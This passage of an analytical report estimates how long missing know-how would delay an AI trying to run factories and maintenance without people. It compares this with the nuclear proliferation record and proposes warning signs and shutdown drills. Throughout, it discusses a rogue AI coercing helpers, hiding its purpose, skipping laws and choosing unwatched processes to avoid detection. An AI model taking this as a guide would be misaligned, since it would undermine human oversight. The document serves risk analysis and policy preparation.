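Now suppose the book hadn't mentioned grease and the AI didn't think to vary it. The AI spends 20 days adjusting everything else, and the reading stays low. It can then hang ten different crystals in five ways each, all in one round, to see whether the loss comes from the crystal or the suspension. This test would have quickly exposed the crystal that Checkhov had described wrongly, provided some of the others were good. Here it shows that the problem is in the suspension. The AI spends five days on such checks and ten days searching a second list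 of possible causes (both figures are assumed). If grease is on that list, the AI needs another 20 days to adjust everything together and one day to measure a new crystal, for a total of 56 days.

Each further list adds 15 days, and grease may not be on any of them. So the delay is three weeks if the decisive variable is on the first list, eight weeks if it is on the second, and unlimited if the AI never lists it.

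### Factories and repair work without people

Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers a much larger project, an economy that runs and expands without human workers. It uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others, together with the equipment each industry needs. It calculates that if robots and computers did all the work and all the output went into growth, the American economy could double in about a year with present methods. With plants running as they do now, making the robots and computing power ten times as expensive raises the doubling time only from 1.2 years to 2.1.

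Today's economy couldn't start growing that fast, because it makes too few machine tools and too little metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*'s model of the transition, energy output first doubles after about four years and doubles again roughly two years later. If plants run day and night, the model projects more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year.

These figures depend on the robots being able to do the work. A later part of the series examines whether they can by sorting the tasks in the jobs such an economy needs. More than half would be unnecessary without human workers or could be done remotely. Operating machines such as cranes accounts for another 6%, and inspecting things or reading instruments for 8%. The remaining 33% need movement and dexterity. About half of this manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors, and 18% (about 6% of all the labour) is installation,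 maintenance and repair.

According to the series, maintenance is the hardest work to automate. Breakdowns are irregular, the work is often in cramped spaces, and some of it must be done by feel, such as tightening a fastener inside a cabinet. Loose cables are also hard for robots to handle. The series' rough guess is that a few percent of tasks would defeat automation if it had to happen today. Some of these tasks could be avoided by swapping whole modules and repairing them on a bench. That works best in new plants designed for it, so old equipment remains the hardest case.

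The series argues that an AI able to do remote work must already be good at acquiring tacit knowledge. This seems plausible as a claim about ability, but it leaves open how long the learning takes. An AI could read ten thousand legal files overnight, while a robot learning to repair pumps has to wait for pumps to fail or break some on purpose.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, reaches a similar growth rate by simpler calculations. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, so reproducing that capital would take about two years, or perhaps one with better management. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to allow for building new factories in a hurry, shortens it because AI planning is cheap, and again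 gets about a year. Elsewhere, it gives the estimate as "a few years". Both calculations assume that AI already controls robots as well as people control their bodies, so they estimate the time needed to obtain equipment and provide little evidence about know-how.

Forethought also expects an earlier stage in which people wearing cameras and microphones do physical work under an AI's direction. Forethought thinks better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs could together raise output about tenfold. The AI would still depend on people during this stage, but it would record their work throughout.

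### Whether robots need a human sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks companies are recording the wrong thing, because a film of a hand at work leaves out what its roughly 17,000 touch receptors sense. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and transmit them, and nobody has done this for touch. Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

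He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled several attempts and took four times as long, but she did light the match. If a robot without touch were four times as slow, four robots could make up for it on many jobs, though not on those where fumbling damaged the part.

The series replies similarly that people with simple hook prostheses farm and weld. Brooks cites fifteen everyday tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson had set as a challenge for humanoids, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within months, according to the series, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with cameras and simple grippers. Holson then set harder tasks, which robots had not yet done when the series discussed them. Brooks's argument is therefore weaker for ordinary handling than for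 work done without seeing. It also concerns humanoids meant to match human hands, whereas a factory can often mount the tool directly on a robot arm.

### An estimate of about four years

The following inputs are for fitting out 1,000 plants:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time until enough robots and energy are available | 4 years | The series |
| First robots ready for practice | After 6 months | Assumed |
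| Rounds of practice on repair work | 30 | Assumed |
| Time per round | 2 weeks | Assumed |
| Plants fitted at once | 250 | Assumed |
| Time to fit each group | 3 months | Assumed |

If the steps run one after another, they take 6.2 years, with four for the equipment, 1.2 for learning and one for fitting. If they overlap, the AI finishes learning in month 20 and fits three groups of plants while factories are still making the remaining robots. The last group is ready three months after the last robots arrive, so the total is 4.25 years. On these inputs, learning the know-how adds nothing to the wait for equipment, and fitting adds three months.

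This agrees with the series, but it assumes that each round is mainly retraining. If Brooks is right, some rounds will need a new hand with better sensors. Assuming each version of the hand takes 18 months to design, make and test, and the fourth is good enough, development takes six years. Installing it in all the plants takes another year, for a total of seven. Brooks would probably consider even this too quick, though his own forecast doesn't assume that a superhuman AI designs the hands.

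The four-year estimate for equipment may also be too low, because the model assumes a planner who invests wherever growth will be fastest, and no strikes, wars or long disputes over permits. But an AI that only had to keep its existing computers running wouldn't need to double the energy supply, so it might need less time.

### The last 1% of the work

Holden Karnofsky, who started the project from which Binder's series grew, had earlier forecast explosive technological progress if AI could automate all the work behind it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he asks what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of that work. The remaining 1% might hold up everything else, for example if an AI could propose experiments but not run them. He replies that fully automating a few industries, such as computers, solar panels, and mining and manufacturing robots, might be enough. But he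 admits he hasn't shown how an AI would do this.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. If people had to do only 1% of tasks, production could grow 100-fold. The freed workers would have to learn the tasks that were hardest to automate, which may also be hard to teach, but AI instructions through an earpiece would help.

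Binder's answer works for an economy in which people are willing to help, but not for an AI that wants to manage without them. If people do 1% of the work and all refuse, output may stop once something breaks that only they can repair. So needing people for 1% of the work might hardly slow growth but still keep the AI dependent on them for years.

Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, debated this kind of independence with Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that, within ten years, AI could maintain itself and expand if everyone died. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Cotra suggests there may be an earlier stage at which a few thousand people, directed by AI, could do what the robots can't. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of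 its work, that person has to be in Chile. The number matters for a takeover because an AI could bribe or coerce a few thousand helpers much more easily than several million.

### A part that has to last thirty years

A steel component in a hot reactor may have to last for decades, and its failure could be disastrous. Hot metal under load slowly changes shape, which engineers call *creep*. *INL-led team completes 12-year quest to add alloy to ASME toolkit* (Federal Laboratory Consortium, 2020) reports that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) design code for such parts lets engineers extrapolate creep tests to three times their length. Thirty years of service would therefore need ten years of testing.

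An AI might try to finish sooner by testing hotter samples. As with the electronic parts aged in an oven, this is safe only if heat speeds up the same process that causes failure in service, but the mechanism of creep can change after years of use. Long tests in Japan showed that engineers had overestimated the 100,000-hour strength of several power-station steels, and the permitted stresses had to be lowered.

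If the AI doesn't trust tests at higher temperatures, it needs a year to make several batches of the metal and set up the equipment (assumed), ten years for one round of testing, and six months to make and install the part (assumed), for a total of 11.5 years. It needs at least one round however intelligent it is. More intelligence can help it avoid a second, and so can testing a thousand alloys side by side in case the favourite fails.

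The project that added Alloy 617 to the ASME code took a similar time, 12 years, but committee votes took up three of those years, and an AI acting outside the law could skip them.

However, the AI could start using the part earlier if it approved the material in stages. *Code Qualification of Alloy 709 for High Temperature Reactor Applications* (2025) describes an American programme to approve a stainless steel first for 100,000 hours, then for 300,000 and 500,000 as results come in. The first stage covers 11.4 years of service and needs about 3.8 years of tests, so the AI could have the part in place after 5.3 years, including the time to make and install it. The test samples would stay more than four years older than the installed part, so the AI would probably have some warning of a failure.

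The AI may not need the new alloy. Before Alloy 617 was approved, designers of high-temperature reactors had five materials to choose from, while designers of ordinary reactors may have 50 or 100. An AI that needed electricity could build an ordinary reactor from steel that has already lasted for decades, or use solar panels and replace them one at a time.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and holds the others fixed. The changed values are assumptions unless the row cites a source.

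| Estimate | Change | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sapphire: 3 weeks | 500 rigs instead of 50 | 3 weeks |
| | 5 rigs, with the same number of trials | 29 weeks |
| | Half as many rounds | 11 days |
| | 90 days to obtain the rigs | 16 weeks |
| | Grease is only on the second list | 8 weeks |
| | Grease is on no list | No upper limit |
| Factories: 4.25 years | Twice as many rounds of practice | 4.25 years |
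| | Plants run day and night with no construction lag, so equipment takes 2.4 years (the series) | 2.7 years |
| | Robots need four new versions of the hand | 7 years |
| | Robots take 10 to 20 years to become numerous (Lee) | 10 to 20 years |
| Thirty-year part: 11.5 years | Ten times as many alloys tested at once | 11.5 years |
| | Tests trusted to ten times their length | 4.5 years |
| | Tests not trusted beyond their length | 31.5 years |
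| | Approval in stages | 5.3 years |
| | A material already proven in service | 1.5 years at most |

Faster learning saves a lot of time only in the sapphire case. In the factories, the AI finishes learning early anyway because it has to wait for robots, and in the last case it has to wait for metal to creep.

### The premises that matter most

People who expect a short delay and people who expect a long one disagree about several things at once. For large projects, these premises seem to matter in roughly the following order:

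1. **Whether the AI can avoid the slowest item.** Using a proven material cuts the thirty-year part from 11.5 years to 1.5 or less. Bostrom expects a clever designer to find such ways round. Lee thinks many small jobs will remain that can't be designed away.
2. **Whether the right variable is on the list.** In an established industry, somebody has usually found it already, and the AI may be able to buy or hire that knowledge. In a new one, a missing variable could hold up the project for longer than everything else put together.
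3. **Whether today's robot bodies are good enough.** A round of retraining may take two weeks, but a new hand may take more than a year. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack better brains. Brooks thinks they lack touch, and Lee also worries about their durability.
4. **How fast robots can multiply.** The series expects tens of millions within a few years. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to at least 100 million.
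5. **How fast the AI learns.** Once it learns faster than equipment arrives or materials age, further improvement saves little.

Suppose robots break down so often that each one works for a week and then spends two weeks away for repair. Only a third of them are working at any time, so the AI needs three times as many. The series' calculation with tenfold costs suggests that an economy could support this. But if only people can do the repairs, the AI still depends on them, however many robots it has.

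Cotra and Lee also discuss chip factories. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know which settings each machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, since it is profitable, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

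If a chip takes three months to pass through the factory (assumed) and its faults show only at the end, 80 rounds of corrections would take 20 years. If instruments can find the faults after each step and a round takes a week (assumed), the same 80 rounds would take about a year and a half. To choose between these figures, we would need to know how many of the specialists' settings can be checked before the chip is finished.

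## Whether people could make use of the delay

A four-year delay gives people four years to respond only if they notice the danger on the first day. The time available to respond is the *response window*, which runs from the first sign that an AI is gaining dangerous physical capability to the point at which people can no longer stop it. In that time, people have to notice the sign, agree on what to do and still be able to do it. Nuclear weapons are the best historical test because people knew from 1945 how dangerous they were, and unwritten know-how seems to have slowed their spread.

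### How know-how slowed the spread of the bomb

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, so people could partly lose the ability to do it (their paper appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996). If nobody designed or built a bomb for about two generations, the people with the skill would die without successors. A country that wanted the bomb again would then have to reinvent much of it, even though the physics would survive in libraries.

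Their first evidence is how badly physicists underestimated the original task. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, drawn up in 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of weapons laboratories. New designers took about five years to become useful, and one experienced designer had tried and failed to write a classified textbook on the subject. Some interviewees had a reason to exaggerate the importance of judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and wanted to show that designers needed the tests. But the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgement mattered.

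Later atomic bomb programmes took longer than the first. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb. The Soviet team still needed four years and, according to its leader, had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

Besides documents, Britain had more than 20 team members who had worked at Los Alamos. They helped to write a manual from memory, but Britain still took five years. It had less money for making plutonium, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff, so the comparison with the Soviet Union doesn't show that experienced people were useless. But the Los Alamos veterans knew only the parts of the work they had done themselves. None of them, for example, knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode.

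Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in 1952, failed with its first two bombs even though its staff could read Los Alamos's documents. One explosion left the tower that held the bomb standing. These failures are less convincing evidence for the importance of unwritten know-how than they look, because the staff had deliberately tried a new material instead of copying a design that worked.

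Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment that seems to count against MacKenzie and Spinardi. Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design but didn't have to build it, and a lot of the trouble in real programmes came from casting, machining and assembly.

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves raise several objections. Almost every country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, so we can't tell how much of the time went on design. Later countries knew that a bomb was possible, and they could buy equipment that the first designers had to invent. Of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, three made that step faster than it did. Know-how therefore explains some of the delay, but we don't know how much.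 MacKenzie and Spinardi compare it to friction because it might slow a country down enough for others to detect what it was doing.

The historian Michael Aaron Dennis reaches a similar conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. He calls missing know-how a "show slower" that gives governments time for diplomacy and economic pressure.

### Why later programmes took even longer

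Bomb programmes became slower even though textbooks improved and equipment became easier to buy. According to the summary by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, all seven countries that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

These figures come from *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2012 book by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who blames bad management. Hymans explains that the early programmes mostly let scientists and engineers control their own work. China's did too, because the general in charge protected his experts from Mao's politics, and it tested a bomb after nine years. Iraq's leaders distrusted and interfered with their scientists, and the country spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any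 highly enriched uranium. Libya bought a complete kit for a uranium enrichment plant and blueprints for a bomb, but much of the equipment was still in its packing crates when inspectors came to remove it.

Two of the book's reviewers in the McAllister and colleagues roundtable doubt that management explains so much. Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam Hussein left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. He thinks Hymans neglects Iraq's weak industry and shortage of skilled technical staff. Matthew Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union succeeded faster than any country except the United States, although its government was not known for respecting institutional limits.

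If Kampani is right, an AI without skilled technicians would face much the same problem as Iraq, but if Hymans is right, an AI could avoid a good deal of the trouble because its copies wouldn't have to please a dictator. The nuclear record is therefore reasonable evidence that a delay can occur, but the average of 17 years is a poor guide to how long an AI would take.

### Noticing the danger

Even a very large programme can go unnoticed. Inspectors and Western intelligence services found out about Iraq's uranium enrichment programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Dennis suggests that analysts had expected Iraq to start from the methods other countries had most recently used. Instead, it used calutrons, machines that the Americans had used in the Second World War. An AI might also choose an old process that nobody was watching, particularly if the machines were easier to make.

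Iraq had to hide its work, but a company that teaches robots to replace pump seals can film its workers, run trials and advertise the result openly. A demonstration can show a factory owner that the robot is good at the job, but not whether it is also helping an AI learn to manage without people. That depends on who controls the robots and for what purpose. An AI hiding that purpose could work normally until it no longer needed people's help.

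An AI that wanted to replace its human workers would need robots, spare parts and electricity in large quantities, and these would be much harder to hide than the model itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that governments could control nuclear weapons to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck. That is true of a model that fits on a disk, but governments can track the equipment and electricity it would need to replace people. They could then see when the danger was becoming possible, though not whether any AI intended to use the machines in this way. A government that expected robots to make the country richer might not want to know about the danger.

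### Agreeing on a response

Everyone noticed Hiroshima, but governments were slow to agree on controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, was founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb. By then, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested their own. Hymans adds that inspections and export bans remained weak until the early 1990s. Since the slowdown was already obvious in the 1970s and 1980s, he argues that the treaty can't be its main cause. The delay gave governments enough time to strengthen weak rules, but only for the countries that had not yet built a bomb.

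American states have regulated AI much faster than that. California legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it came into force a year later. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, and the audits start in 2028.

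The table compares these times with two of the delays estimated earlier: eight weeks for the sapphire measurement if the AI overlooks the grease at first, and 4.25 years (51 months) for running factories without people.

| Response | Time it takes | Fits into 8 weeks? | Fits into 51 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report in New York | 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Incident report in California | 15 days | Yes | Yes |
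| SB 53, from proposal to force | 12 months | No | Yes |
| Illinois law, from signature to first audits | About 18 months | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act, from proposal to force | 22 months | No | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from Hiroshima to force | 25 years | No | No |

The 51 months leave less time for legislation than the table suggests, because nobody proposes a law before noticing the problem. If legislators became alarmed halfway through, a law that took as long as the RAISE Act would come into force with less than four months left, and if they became alarmed after 30 months, it would come too late.

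These laws also mostly require companies to report information rather than stop what they are doing. Companies must report incidents such as a loss of control that injures someone, but a robot learning to repair turbines would not count as one. An official who already has the power to stop a system can act much sooner than a legislature can create that power, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

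AI may also speed up technology without speeding up lawmaking. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI could produce a century of progress in a decade. At that pace, the 22 months of the RAISE Act would contain as much new technology as 18 years do now. They illustrate the problem with the Cuban missile crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, so legislators should have more time to respond to the physical work in this report than to progress in software.

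### Acting while it is still possible

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most general argument that people will have time to act. In a guide to their views, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from a new AI capability to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers develop the capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

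Narayanan and Kapoor think a cleverer AI wouldn't remove these limits, because many of them lie outside the AI. Even an AI that improved its own design would need people to test its products, trust them and reorganise their work. Because the benefits and the harm both come when people put AI to use, Narayanan and Kapoor see many opportunities to change course, and they think policy should concentrate on this later stage.

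They acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that their argument works less well for attackers. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for the hospital to reorganise. Against this kind of danger, they rely on *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would pay more people to find software flaws, help power grids and schools test their defences, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to restricting AI models, partly because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They admit that governments have done too little to build resilience, because it needs many agencies to work together.

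An AI trying to manage without people would still have to wait for factories to make robots and for the robots to learn the work, but it could ignore permits and wouldn't need to persuade 300 machinists to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades includes delays that such an AI would avoid, so it would be too long in this case, though their point about physical limits still applies.

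Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggests in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments use the time to prepare. She uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the period between the first AI with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability to almost everyone. Once a leading company's model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, governments know what criminals may soon be able to do, and can stockpile protective equipment, invest in vaccines and watch for outbreaks. They can lengthen the buffer by slowing the ability's spread or by predicting the ability earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to prepare for harmful abilities that they couldn't keep from spreading.

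Toner doesn't apply this to an AI that takes power for itself, and she is much less hopeful about that case. Her buffer exists because people can learn from the most advanced models what those with worse intentions will have later. They get no such warning if the most advanced model is itself the danger. But missing know-how creates another delay, between when an AI can plan to do without people and when it has the skills and machines to do it. People could use that time much as Toner suggests, for instance by making sure that staff can still run power stations by hand.

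People might also be able to get good advice from another AI. Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI that rival companies will probably match the first superhuman AI within a few months. If the first AI went rogue, it would then face people who had the second-best AI to advise them and who started out with nearly all the money, factories and weapons. This argument is much stronger if the delay is four years than if it is eight weeks, because rivals might not catch up in eight weeks. It also requires the second AI to be trustworthy. If companies train their models in similar ways, the second AI may share the fault that made the first one dangerous.

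Commercial progress could remove much of the delay before anyone is alarmed. The factory estimate includes four years of waiting for robots and energy. If companies had already built all the robots for ordinary customers, only 60 weeks of learning and a year of fitting would remain, or about 26 months. If they had also trained the robots to do repairs for those customers, very little delay would be left. A country that has a long delay today could therefore have little time to respond in ten years, even if no AI has done anything suspicious by then.

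By then, people may also find it hard to switch the system off. After California's order, Waymo could pause its freeway rides in other states too, because its passengers had other ways to travel. A city whose water supply depends on an AI can't pause it unless somebody still knows how to run the pumps. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about losing the skills to make bombs also applies to waterworks and power stations. Suppose technicians work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread. If robots take over the work that apprentices used to do, a quarter of the technicians will have retired after ten years and half after 20, with nobody to replace them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament hard to reverse. Losing it could also make dependence on AI hard to reverse, even if every manual survived.

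### Signs that would turn a delay into a warning

A useful warning sign has to appear early and be hard to hide. Unfortunately, most of the candidates also have innocent explanations:

| Sign | What an inspector could measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A plant runs for longer and longer without human repairs | Hours of human maintenance per month | Ordinary automation |
| Robots repair other robots | Share of repairs that need a person | Cheaper maintenance |
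| A firm keeps breaking and mending equipment it neither uses nor sells | Purchases of pumps, valves and test rigs | A new repair business |
| A firm stockpiles spare parts and the machines to make them | Orders compared with normal wear | Fear of shortages |
| A firm with unclear ownership hires whole teams with a rare skill | Groups of resignations at specialist suppliers | A new competitor |
| An AI places orders or hires people without approval | Company records, checked against the people named in them | A software error |

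The first two signs show how close AI is to managing without people. The others are better evidence of what a person or an AI intends. Unapproved orders would be the most alarming, because a company can quickly check whether a software error caused them.

Inspectors would do better to look for combinations of signs. Suppose 10,000 firms use maintenance robots and an AI secretly controls one of them. If a sign appears in 90% of dangerous firms and 1% of ordinary ones, it will usually catch the dangerous firm but also raise about 100 false alarms. If inspectors wait until a firm shows two such signs, and the signs are independent, they can expect about one false alarm and still have an 81% chance of catching the dangerous firm. Real signs wouldn't be fully independent, since a growing repair business would buy both pumps and spare parts.

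Narayanan and Kapoor are planning their own early-warning system, which would detect when AI agents have become capable enough to transform particular fields, according to AI as Normal Technology. In a similar test for physical know-how, testers could put robots in a plant new to them, break something, and record how much human help the robots needed. A government could decide beforehand what result would trigger inspections or a limit on new robots, and give a regulator the power to act on it. The 22 months of lawmaking would then happen before the warning.

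Plants could also test whether people can still take over. Once a year, the staff would disconnect the AI and run the plant themselves, keeping the date off any computer the AI can read. If they needed two hours to take control one year and two days the next, the owner would know that the response window was closing, and could hire apprentices while there were still technicians to teach them.
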